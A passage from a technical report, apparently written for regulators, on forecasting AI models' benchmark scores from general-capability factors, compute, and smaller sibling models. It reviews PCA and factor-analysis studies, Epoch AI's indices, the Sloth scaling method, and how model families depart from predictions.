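The first component's share of the variance may also depend on when the models were released. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran PCA on the same four benchmarks for models from different periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a change, as Krakauer acknowledges. Saturation could also explain the drop, because once all the models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise and correlate weakly with anything.

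### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of newer benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, using models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, much less than in Ruan and colleagues' data. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it again looks like general capability.

Epoch checked whether the other components were more than noise by comparing them with components from random tables of the same shape, a method known as parallel analysis. All of them looked like noise except the second, which was borderline. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or completes long tasks on its own, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that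 scored lowest were all from OpenAI, which is how it got the name "Claudiness".

The statistical evidence for this component is weak. Epoch also filled gaps in the table with estimates from each model's five nearest neighbours, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known work at the time, especially on coding agents. This would matter to the official because two models with the same general capability can still differ on a particular kind of test if their developers had different priorities. The data end around the time of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so those priorities may have changed since.

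### Whether correlated scores imply a common ability

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. Epoch regards this small difference as support for a single index. Some of the correlations are imprecise because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included.

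High correlations can also arise without any shared ability. Imagine a group of old models and an equally large group of new ones. Within each group, chemistry scores and coding scores are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the new models average 60 points more than the old ones on both tests, the correlation across all the models is 0.90. If they average only 10 points more, the correlation is 0.20.

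Epoch warns of this effect in its own figures. One of the benchmarks it uses, from the testing organisation METR, measures how long a task models can complete and covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests.

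An official comparing the newest models from developers A and B needs the correlation among models of similar age and strength. Frontier models differ little in general capability. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' ranking lie within about 0.2 units of one another, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. A factor that reliably distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5 may be little help in predicting which of two current rivals would do better on a particular test.

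Model size can inflate correlations in the same way. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Parameter count explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. He did not adjust for the amount or quality of training text, so some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in those.

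Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, and argues that it no longer dominates once size is added to the equations. His results give that argument limited support. The conversion to logits had already broken up the dominant factor, and adding size afterward hardly changed the shares of the three largest factors. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. The objection matters less for prediction than for psychology. An official estimating a score need not mind if general capability partly reflects scale, provided that it also reflects how well the developer used that scale.

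Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the one-factor assumption in *AI Cartography*. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which questions depend on which factors, then check how well each specification matches the data. They compared six specifications using individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred the one with a general factor that affects every answer and a separate factor for each benchmark.

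Hardy and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure related abilities, but that one factor is not sufficient. The general factor was strong and remained stable when they changed the selection of questions. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, even the one-factor version assigned the higher probability to the correct one 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the preferred version.

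The benchmark factors still mattered for particular skills. A model's size strongly affected the general factor and had an additional effect on academic knowledge, but it had almost no effect on the factor specific to instruction following. That factor depended mainly on whether the developer had trained the model to follow instructions. The benchmarks' names described these narrower factors imperfectly, since some of the more flexible statistical models fitted well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

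Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave an order similar to the leaderboard's, with a correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place. The general factor can therefore place a model roughly, but it is much less reliable for ordering the very best models, which a regulator is most likely to ask about.

### The case for a single scale

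Ho and colleagues agree that one number cannot fully describe a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative, and they defend it by its results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, although they had fitted it to those same scores. They also used capability to predict METR's measure of task length, fitting the relation on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks works better than relying on one. It is weaker evidence for a common ability, because newer models do better on both capability and task length.

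A single scale can also compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-5. No individual benchmark can do this, because a test hard enough to measure GPT-5 is far too hard for GPT-2. Epoch still supplements its general index with separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have an ECI of 160 for mathematics but 155 overall. The cybersecurity index includes tests that are not part of the general index, and a model needs only two relevant results to receive a value. If B's model has a cybersecurity value, it should be a better starting point than the general index for an official concerned about cyberattacks.

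The statistics don't show why a general factor exists. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* cautions against treating such factors as causes, and Krakauer likewise separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single mechanism produces it. Epoch AI's article on the second component describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world.

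The difference matters most for a skill that developers do not try to improve. A model with high general capability would probably have that skill anyway in the deep world, but might lack it in the contingent world, where an estimate from ordinary benchmarks could be much too high. The estimate could also be too low if one developer had trained for the skill and its rivals had not. Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether scores on a new benchmark of an unusual skill, one that models have not seen in training, follow general capability. Choosing such a skill is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

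## Using smaller siblings to correct for the family

If developer B has already released a smaller model of the same family, the official can measure how well the family performs for its compute before anyone tests the large model. The smaller model's residual is how far its score lies above or below the curve for other developers' models. If the whole family is offset from that curve by the same amount, the official can add this residual to the large model's predicted score.

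### Borrowing the slope and measuring the offset

Since one sibling can fix only the height of the family's curve, the official takes the slope from other families. On the logit scale the estimate is

logit(target) = logit(sibling) + b × log₁₀(target compute / sibling compute)

where b is the slope of the pooled regression. The pooled intercept has dropped out, and so have the absolute compute figures. Only the ratio between the two models matters, which an outsider may be able to guess more accurately than either figure.

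The pooled line fitted earlier, with a slope of 1.0, underestimated every Qwen1.5 model's MMLU score. The table shows the results of using one small sibling to correct the line.

| Target model | Pooled line alone | Corrected with the 4B sibling | Corrected with the 7B sibling | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 48% | 68% | – | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 56% | 74% | 69% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 64% | 80% | 76% | 74% |
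| Qwen1.5-72B | 69% | 84% | 80% | 77% |

Correcting with the 4B model turns underestimates of 8 to 14 points into overestimates of 5 to 7, while correcting with the 7B model leaves errors of at most 3 points. Much of the remaining error comes from using other families' slope of 1.0 logits per tenfold increase in compute, when Qwen1.5's own slope is only 0.75. This error, in logits, is the difference between the slopes multiplied by log₁₀ of the compute ratio between the target and the sibling, so a sibling close in size to the target is more reliable than a tiny one.

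An official with scores for two smaller siblings could instead draw a line through them, without borrowing a slope from other families. For Qwen1.5-72B, the line through the 4B and 7B models gives 71%, 6 points too low. The 72B model is almost three times as far from the 4B model in log compute as the 7B model is, so extrapolating nearly triples any chance error in the two small models' scores. A borrowed slope may be wrong for the family, but it does not depend on two noisy scores.

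### How Sloth works

Sloth, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, applies this idea to many benchmarks at once. It attaches the family's offset to a few underlying skills instead of to each benchmark. For each skill k,

skill = a + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

Size is the number of parameters and tokens is the amount of training text. Each family has its own intercept a for each skill. The three slopes also differ between skills but are the same for all families. The formula comes from economics, where researchers use it to compare how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into output. Here the intercept measures how efficiently a family turns parameters and text into skill, and it includes the effects of everything else the developer did, including data quality and post-training.

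The product term lets the effect of size depend on the amount of training text, and vice versa. The gain per unit of log(size) is β₁ + β₃ log(tokens), so if β₃ is positive, families trained on more text gain more from added parameters. If β₃ is zero and β₁ equals β₂, the formula depends only on the product of size and tokens, and so reduces to a formula in training compute.

The skills then determine the score on benchmark j:

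score = g + (1 − g) × σ(c + λ₁ skill₁ + … + λ_d skill_d)

Here g is the guessing rate, c reflects how easy the benchmark is, and the λs are the benchmark's loadings on the d skills. These parameters differ between benchmarks but are the same for every family. In the basic version, σ is the ordinary sigmoid. In the full version, a small neural network learns a separate curve for each benchmark, constrained so that more skill never lowers the score.

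A computer adjusts all the constants together until the predicted scores are close to the actual ones. The researchers count errors above about one percentage point in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so that a few unusual scores have less influence. The search can settle on a poor solution, so the researchers may need to run it from several starting points, but each fit takes only seconds on a laptop.

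This arrangement needs few constants. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 families, basic Sloth has 159 constants, whereas a compute curve with a separate intercept for every family and benchmark has 396. A new family adds three intercepts to Sloth and 12 to the compute curve. Twelve scores from one sibling are more than enough to estimate Sloth's three.

It also means the sibling need not have taken the test. If other developers' models have taken it, their results show how scores on the test depend on the skills, and the sibling's ordinary benchmark scores show how strong B's family is in those skills. This could help a regulator whose dangerous-capability test has never been run on any of B's models.

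Maia Polo and colleagues tried a version of this for Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned counterpart. They fitted Sloth without either model, predicted both models' skills, and used a separate regression to turn those skills into scores on HumanEval, which tests writing short programs. They describe the accuracy as decent. For AgentBench, which tests multi-step tasks, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting. Overfitting is likely to be a problem for tests of cyberattack skills too, because they probably resemble AgentBench more than HumanEval and few models will have scores on them.

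Sloth also needs the size and number of training tokens of both the sibling and the target, which closed developers often do not disclose. An official who can only guess these figures may have to use the simpler formula with a guessed compute ratio.

### What one sibling is worth

To test Sloth, Maia Polo and colleagues used the 12 benchmarks in the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They took one test family at a time, gave the method only the smallest model's scores from that family, and predicted the scores of the larger models. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, so that the method was not fitted to near-copies of the models it was predicting.

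Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of curves fitted separately to each benchmark using model size and training tokens, and it often did better than the compute-based methods. A curve with no family-specific constants usually predicted poorly. Another method predicted principal components from compute and converted them back into scores, but its curves were often too flat and underestimated the larger models' scores.

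A later comparison by Cai and colleagues, who include all five Sloth researchers, gives average errors for about ten held-out models, among them Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B. For methods that can be run with two to five skills, the table gives the range of average errors.

| Method | Own intercept for the family? | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, one curve for all families | No | 14.2 |
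| Size and tokens, one curve for all families | No | 11.0 |
| Training compute, shared slope | Yes | 4.8 |
| Size and tokens, shared slopes | Yes | 6.1 |
| Sloth with an ordinary sigmoid | Yes | 7.0–8.8 |
| Sloth with learned curves | Yes | 5.9–11.7 |
| Cai and colleagues' own model | Yes | 7.1–8.8 |

The description of this comparison is inconsistent. According to it, the fit excluded the test models' families, but estimating a family's intercept requires data from that family, and the paper's main experiment kept the smaller siblings in the fit. The figures are therefore best read as prediction errors when data from a smaller sibling is available.

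The drop in average error from 14.2 to 4.8 points probably overstates how much a sibling helps. The pooled compute curve has errors of 23 to 26 points on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR, Zhang and colleagues' ceiling for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP was only about 54%, so an average error of 26 points suggests that the curve fits badly. Without those three benchmarks, the simple average still falls from about 9 points to 4. The family intercept did not help on difficult mathematics, where its error was 8.2 points and the pooled curve's was 7.9.

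The simplest correction had the lowest average error, although its lead over the best version of Sloth is small given the number of models. Most of the benefit seems to come simply from knowing the family's offset. Skills are more useful when the sibling has no score on the benchmark being predicted, because the simplest correction requires one.

The flexibility of learned curves can also make predictions worse. On difficult mathematics, Sloth with two skills had an average error of 38.5 points with learned curves, against 11.0 with a fixed sigmoid. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that a learned curve is not guaranteed to work for a model very different from those in the data. An official extrapolating to a frontier model should prefer the fixed sigmoid.

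Sloth with one intercept shared by all families came close to the full version on some benchmarks, but its results for individual families on the first leaderboard are much less even. With three skills and learned curves, two families had average errors of more than 14 points under the shared intercept, which fell to 5.3 and 9.5 when each family had its own intercept. For a third family, the same change raised the error from 1.5 points to 7.6, evidently because the family's smallest model was unrepresentative of its larger ones.

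The shared-intercept test is also easier than the official's problem, because the smallest member of the test family remained in the data. The test therefore does little to remove Sloth's main limitation, which is that it usually requires a model from the family.

### Treating the family offset as a random draw

If a model has no scored sibling, Sloth can only give its family the common intercept. Cai and colleagues keep the same formula for skills but treat the intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They use 285 models in 170 families to estimate how the intercepts for different skills vary together.

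For an unseen family, this distribution describes where the family's intercept might lie. The official can draw many possible intercepts from it, calculate a score for each, and see how widely the scores spread. Once a sibling has scores, the model combines them with the distribution and narrows the range. The same calculation therefore works for families with any number of scored siblings, including none.

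As a simplified example, suppose that a model of the target's size from an average family would score 50%, family offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and individual models scatter around their family's curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits.

- With no sibling, the central estimate is 50%, and about two-thirds of families would lie between 31% and 69%.
- A sibling then scores 1.0 logit above the curve. The best estimate of the family's offset is 1.0 × 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.8 logits, because part of the sibling's good result was probably luck.
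- The central estimate rises to 69%, and the two-thirds range for the family narrows to between 61% and 76%, before any allowance for the target's own scatter.

Sloth would tend to attribute the full 1.0 logit to the family and predict 73%. Pulling a single result towards the average instead reduces the error from an unusual sibling, but it would also underestimate a family that really is exceptional.

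The model's predictions for an unseen family depend on which families the researchers included, and they describe these as a working grouping, not a sample from all possible families. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. For example, the data include several variants of Suzume, which is a multilingual adaptation of Llama 3, and an altered version of Yi's chat model. The calculation treats the families as independent, but because many share a base model, the 170 families provide less evidence about how much developers differ than their number suggests. A leading developer's flagship may also be atypical of the group, as with the compute ceiling.

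The researchers' main test of the resulting prediction intervals also kept smaller siblings in the data, so it supports using the model when a sibling is available. The claim about a family with no scored members follows from the mathematics, but this test did not cover that case.

### Borrowing the size effect when predicting loss

To predict loss, Choshen and colleagues took the constants A and α, which describe the effect of model size, from an earlier study of other models. They estimated the other three constants from a single smaller model of the target family, using the losses recorded at different points in its training. One training run can show the effect of the amount of text, which grows during the run, but not the effect of size, which stays fixed.

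The borrowed size effect worked for most families. The main exception was T5-Pile, whose architecture differs from the other models'. Borrowing can work even though the constants differ so much, partly because they vary together. Families with a larger A also tend to have a larger α, and the two differences partly cancel. Three principal components captured more than 99% of the variation in all five constants.

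Retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to about 4%, so the researchers consider a 4% error roughly the best anyone can expect. By that standard, the OLMo error mentioned earlier is excellent, and the OPT-175B errors of 15 to 37% are large. A crude rule that assumes the target will be no better than the best small model was wrong by 18% on average across the families. Borrowing constants to predict a much larger model can therefore do worse than this rule does on average.

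The study also shows that one unusual sibling can spoil an estimate. In the Pythia family, adding a model of 2.8 billion parameters made predictions worse. The researchers tried to identify such models by leaving out one size at a time and predicting it from the rest. This failed. In 58% of cases, removing the model that seemed not to fit gave a worse final prediction than removing any other model would have. They recommend using five models to be safe when fitting a law to a family.

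The method predicts loss rather than benchmark scores. It also needs records from inside the training run. For a rival's closed model, the developer would have to supply those records.

### When the slope does not carry over

A sibling is a reliable guide only if its family gains about as much from scale as other families do. Maia Polo and colleagues show that families differ in how much they gain from added parameters alone. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, scores hardly rose with parameter count in the Pythia family but rose steeply in Qwen2, a difference they attribute to Pythia having been trained on much less text. The product term in Sloth is meant to capture this pattern, so that all families can still share the same slopes once the amount of training text is known.

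Later estimates only partly support that explanation. Cai and colleagues found a clear positive product term for instruction following, but for the skill anchored to BIG-Bench Hard it was 0.010 with a standard error of 0.050, indistinguishable from zero. They also found that mathematics depended more on training text than on model size, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, which includes mathematics in their analysis, depended mainly on size and little on text. The papers define the skills differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But because closely related methods and overlapping data gave such different slopes, an official who borrows one should try several plausible values.

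An imperfect slope shared across families can be much safer than one estimated from two small models. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave their methods data from each test family's two smallest siblings, they could fit a separate compute slope for each family. On the first leaderboard, this produced average errors of 20.3 and 18.5 points for two families, compared with 7.2 and 6.0 for separate size-and-token curves with shared slopes. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work and suggest that base and post-trained models may gain differently from added size or text.

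#### Post-training

A small base model's scores can be a poor predictor of a large instruction-tuned model's scores. In Sloth's results, instruction tuning changed the instruction-following skill far more than size or training text did. It improved reasoning in some families and worsened it in others. Cai and colleagues compared Yi-1.5 with its chat version and found a clear improvement in instruction following but little difference in other skills.

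A sibling with the same kind of post-training is a better choice than a base model closer in size. But the developer may have spent much more effort on the flagship. If only the flagship received extensive reinforcement learning, the sibling's offset will be too low for it, and the prediction will underestimate its score.

#### A changed recipe

Even models of the same size can differ in recipe. Choshen and colleagues report that Pythia's developers corrected inconsistencies in their code and released two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose losses differed by 40%. Changes in training data had smaller effects. Removing duplicate text lowered Pythia's loss by about 5%, and using a different kind of data in another study changed the loss by about 10%.

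If the developer changed its recipe between the small and the large model, the sibling's residual reflects the old recipe. A sibling released on the same day as the target is more likely to share its data and code than one released a year earlier, though the official would still need the developer to confirm that they match.

#### Distillation

Distillation tends to cause an error in the opposite direction. A distilled sibling scores unusually well for its compute, but the large model it was distilled from had no such teacher and may not share that advantage.

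Suppose the pooled curve predicts 40% for the small model and 70% for the large one, and the small model actually scores 60%. Adding the small model's offset of 0.81 logits would raise the large model's estimate to 84%. If half of the offset came from distillation, the correct figure would be 78%. None of these three studies tests how large this effect is in practice. An official who knows that the sibling is distilled could treat the corrected estimate as probably too high, unless the large model also had advantages that the sibling lacked.

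#### Checking the offset with a second sibling

If the slope is right and two siblings share a recipe, their offsets from the pooled curve should be about equal, so comparing the offsets is a simple check. In the Qwen1.5 example, the offset is 0.82 logits for the 4B model, 0.56 for the 7B model and 0.39 for the 72B model. The first two figures alone suggested that the family's advantage was shrinking with size. Chance could also produce such a drop between two models, so the official should not simply extrapolate it to larger models. A reasonable response is to rely more on the larger sibling and to repeat the estimate with a lower slope. With the 7B model, lowering the slope from 1.0 to 0.75 reduces the estimate for Qwen1.5-72B from 80% to 76%, one point below its actual score.

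## How far families depart from the prediction, and why

A sibling's offset corrects only the error that the whole family shares. If no sibling of developer B's model has been tested, the official cannot make that correction and needs to know how large family errors usually are and what causes them.

### Four parts of a residual

Suppose a family has two models, and both have taken a coding test and a vision test. The table gives invented residuals, in logits, from a curve for other developers' models.

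| Model | Coding test | Vision test |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Larger model | +1.0 | −0.2 |

The four residuals average +0.4. This is the general family effect, an advantage that the family has on both tests. The coding residuals average +0.9, so the family has a further advantage of 0.5 on coding alone. The same calculation gives a disadvantage of 0.5 on vision. Subtracting these effects leaves 0.1 logits in each cell. This remainder combines each model's peculiarities with measurement noise, and a tester can separate the two only by repeating the test.

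In real data, the shared part of a family's departure can be by far the largest. From smallest to largest, the five Qwen1.5 models lie 0.82, 0.56, 0.57, 0.46 and 0.39 logits above the pooled MMLU line. These distances average 0.56, with a standard deviation of only 0.16. MMLU results alone cannot show how much of that 0.56 would carry over to another test.

The random choice of questions adds little error on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. A model that answers 69% correctly has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points on a 100-question test. Differences between runs can be larger. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) reports that scores for two runs on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, stored under model names that differed only in capitalization, differed by up to 11.9 points on an MMLU subject.

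Which parts of the residual remain in the error depends on the information the official starts with. A prediction from compute leaves all four: the general family effect, any family advantage confined to the missing test, whatever is peculiar to the target model, and chance. The target's scores on other tests reflect the first but not the second. A sibling's score on the missing test reflects both. The target's own answers to some of the test's questions also reflect what is peculiar to that model, so the remaining error is mostly chance.

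### Results for families left out of the data

In a held-out-family test, the researcher removes every model of one family, fits the method to the rest and predicts the missing family's scores. Comparing the error with the error for models held out at random shows how much accuracy the method loses when a family is unfamiliar.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) estimated a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. It used 30 other models to choose questions that track the full score without duplicating one another, then fitted a regression that also allows for pairs of questions. The error hardly changed when it held out Qwen, Google, IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and 01.AI in turn.

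Smola started with less information, using a new model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on the others. The predictions relied on correlations between benchmarks among earlier models. He preferred to choose benchmarks that could each stand in for many others. He repeated the test on 11 tables of public scores, grouping models by name, uploading organisation or developer, depending on the table.

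Smola measures accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the earlier models' average score. At an R² of 0.75, the typical error is half what it would be from guessing the average. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

| Study | Scores predicted | Families held out | Result for models drawn at random | Result for unseen families |
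|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Full score, from a tenth of the same test's questions | 5 | Error of 1.90 points | Error of 1.92 points |
| Smola | MMLU subjects | 8 | R² 0.92 | R² 0.90 |
| | First Open LLM Leaderboard | 5 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| | Second Open LLM Leaderboard | 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | MMLU subjects in HELM, a Stanford evaluation project | 6 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | HELM Lite, a broader HELM suite | 6 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
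| | HELM Classic, an older HELM suite | 4 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| | Text-embedding tasks, March 2026 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| | Text-embedding tasks, October 2026 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| | Epoch AI's benchmark collection | 11 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| | Nine leaderboards combined | 9 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | BenchPress, scores mostly from papers and model cards | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Accuracy fell for unseen families in eight of Smola's 11 tables, rose in two and stayed the same in one. The small differences mean little because the figures for unseen families are simple averages over a few families, while the others pool all models, and Smola gives no intervals for the families. The measured drop on MMLU is also probably too small, because fine-tuned models whose names don't show their origin stayed in the data when he removed their family.

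The averages hide large differences in accuracy between families. Among text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, R² was 0.87 for the developer MinishLab but 0.32 for Jina AI. The typical error for MinishLab was 36% of the error from guessing the average, compared with 83% for Jina AI. The five chosen benchmarks barely changed when Smola left a family out, so he attributes the loss of accuracy to differences between the left-out models and those in the data. R² exaggerates some of the differences between families, because a family whose scores lie far from the average gets a higher R² for the same errors in points.

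Of the four tables in which Smola gives separate results for each family, the two that include closed chat models are the most useful to an official. One combines nine leaderboards, and R² there was 0.80 for GPT models, 0.56 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini. The other, BenchPress, resembles what an official would find after an announcement, because it gathers published scores, obtained under different conditions, for 83 models on 49 benchmarks. R² there was 0.30 for Gemini and −0.13 for Claude. These low figures are due in large part to gaps in the table, which leave too few models sharing benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. A simpler estimate of the correlations raised the ordinary R² from 0.05 to 0.29, though that gain could be chance.

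BenchPress also shows that a method's forecast of its own accuracy can be very misleading. For one way of choosing the five benchmarks, the fitted correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.09. On the MMLU table, which has no missing entries, the same kind of forecast was almost exactly right.

Prediction accuracy also depends on how many models have results on the test. When Smola used only a tenth of the models in the combined leaderboards, about a dozen, R² fell from 0.61 to 0.14. On MMLU, a tenth still left hundreds of models, and accuracy did not fall. A dangerous-capability test with results for a dozen models is much closer to the combined-leaderboard case.

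#### Predicting a different kind of test

Smola's five benchmarks may include some that are closely related to the ones he predicts. A regulator may have no results on related benchmarks for B's model, even if it has them for other developers' models. Smola simulated this situation by predicting each group of related benchmarks from five benchmarks outside the group. R² was 0.90 for groups of MMLU subjects, 0.61 for groups on the second Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.37 on the combined leaderboards.

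In this version of the test, the method could take the missing group into account when choosing the five. Without that information, its accuracy on the combined leaderboards fell to 0.28, no better than choosing at random. An official who can ask a developer for a few extra results should therefore request those that best predicted the dangerous-capability test in other models, rather than those that best summarise general ability.

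#### Predicting from a description alone

*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses still less information about the target. (This is a different group from the Cai and colleagues behind the family model in the previous section.) It ranks models for a dataset without running them on it, using 1.62 million published results for about 47,000 models, along with each model's name, description, size and architecture family.

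The method scores a model by adding two terms. The first depends only on the model's size and family, and the second depends on how well its characteristics fit the dataset, the task and the measure of success. During training, the method sometimes hides a model's identity so that it learns to score unfamiliar models from their descriptions.

The researchers held out 375 models by release date. This is an easier test than holding out whole families, because a new model can belong to a family already in the data. The method also outputs a ranking, not a score, so it could indicate that a model from one family will do better than one from another, but not whether either will pass a threshold.

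#### Unfamiliar and stronger

Given a tenth of the test's own answers, Bowyer and colleagues' method was almost as accurate for an unfamiliar family as for a familiar one, but it was much less accurate for unusually strong models. When they fitted it to the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%, its error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points. Fitting it to the weakest 70% still gave an error of 8.6 points.

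Averaging the answers to a random tenth of the questions gave an error of 3.8 points in both cases. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the more elaborate methods rely on patterns among the models they were fitted to, and that stronger models don't follow those patterns. Their method also favours questions of medium difficulty for the earlier models, and a much stronger model may answer nearly all of these correctly.

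Smola found a related problem with Epoch's data. He fitted the correlations to models released before January 2025 and used them to predict later models' scores, with an R² of 0.64. But newer models score far above older ones, and most of that R² came from predicting this general rise. Measured against the newer models' own average, R² was −0.96, and no method he tried scored above zero. An official could use such an estimate to tell that B's new model is stronger than the models of two years ago, but not that it is stronger than A's.

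### The family effect in compute

The model of Cai and colleagues makes it possible to express a typical family difference as an amount of compute. They set the scale so that the family variable has a standard deviation of 1 in each of their four skills. For mathematics, their estimates give

skill = family variable + 0.432 ln(size) + 0.774 ln(tokens) + 0.026 ln(size) × ln(tokens)

where ln is the natural logarithm, size is in billions of parameters and tokens are in trillions. (With these units the formula reproduces their table of the best model sizes for a given budget.)

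For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, both logarithms are zero. Multiplying the parameters and tokens by 2.26 each adds 0.98 through the first two terms and 0.02 through the third, for a total of 1. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 2.26², or about 5.1. A family one standard deviation above the average in mathematics therefore does as well as an average family with about five times the compute.

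The same calculation for the other skills, and for a model as large as Llama-3-70B, gives the following factors.

| Skill | From 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens | From 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Instruction following | 16 | 3.3 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 6.1 | 5.5 |

These figures are rough. If the errors in the two main slopes for mathematics are independent, the factor of 5.1 could plausibly be from 4 to 7. The large change for instruction following comes from its product term, which has more influence as models grow. The result also depends on how a developer uses the extra compute. Starting from the small model, a developer could make up one standard deviation in mathematics with 3.6 times as much text or ten times as many parameters.

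A fivefold difference in efficiency, the example in the section on training compute, is therefore not unusual. If family effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about a third of families are at least that far above or below the average. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles would be almost 60-fold in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between individual models, using a different method and benchmark and adjusting for release date. The two estimates could easily have differed more, given how different the approaches are.

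A family's advantage in one skill helps predict its other skills, but not well enough to replace a direct result. Cai and colleagues found correlations a little above 0.5 between the family effect for reasoning and those for mathematics and common sense. At a correlation of 0.5, knowing a family's reasoning effect exactly would explain a quarter of the variance in its mathematics effect. The standard deviation of the unexplained part would be 0.87 instead of 1.

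### Residuals of the leading developers

When the prediction comes from a single capability score, as in the ECI, that score already reflects how well a family performs overall, so any remaining pattern among one developer's models is specific to certain benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into coding and Google DeepMind puts more into work with images.

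They have reason to be cautious, because many scores in their data come from outside sources, which often ran different models with different software. If one developer's models were run with a better setup, their scores would look the same as if the models were especially good at coding. The named examples also differ in more than their developer, since Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models.

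Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, so the formula predicts scores at most 2 points apart on a benchmark with a slope of 2. But the two developers' models lie at opposite ends of the second component that Epoch AI found, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five highest and two later versions of GPT-4o among the five lowest. This suggests that Claude would tend to score higher on tests of operating a computer and GPT-4o on tests of vision.

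These models date from 2024, so an official should not simply add their residuals to the prediction for a current Claude or GPT model. It is safer to treat residuals of that size as possible for any developer, and to look for recent results on similar tests.

### Why families differ

Cai and colleagues say that later versions of their model should explicitly include factors such as post-training, synthetic text and the mixture of training data. For now, an official has to infer the causes of a family effect from other evidence.

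#### Size, text and data

Part of the apparent family effect in a compute regression comes from how families divide compute between parameters and training tokens. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses the same compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. According to Cai and colleagues' estimates, the smaller model would lead in mathematics by 0.9 standard deviations of the family variable, and the larger would lead in common sense by 1.3.

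An official who knows both numbers can correct for this. Correcting for the content of the training text is harder. CodeLlama's extra training on computer code is public knowledge, but there is no simple rule for how far that should put the model behind on MMLU.

#### Post-training

Compute can be a poor substitute for post-training, as the factor of 16 for instruction following in a small model shows. But post-training does not raise all scores equally. Cai and colleagues cite research by Song and others, who found that more instruction data improved scores in subjects such as history and creative writing but often left graduate mathematics and biology unchanged. A family trained on more instruction data would then score better than predicted on one test and about as predicted on another, even if both tests were labelled "knowledge".

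#### Training for the test

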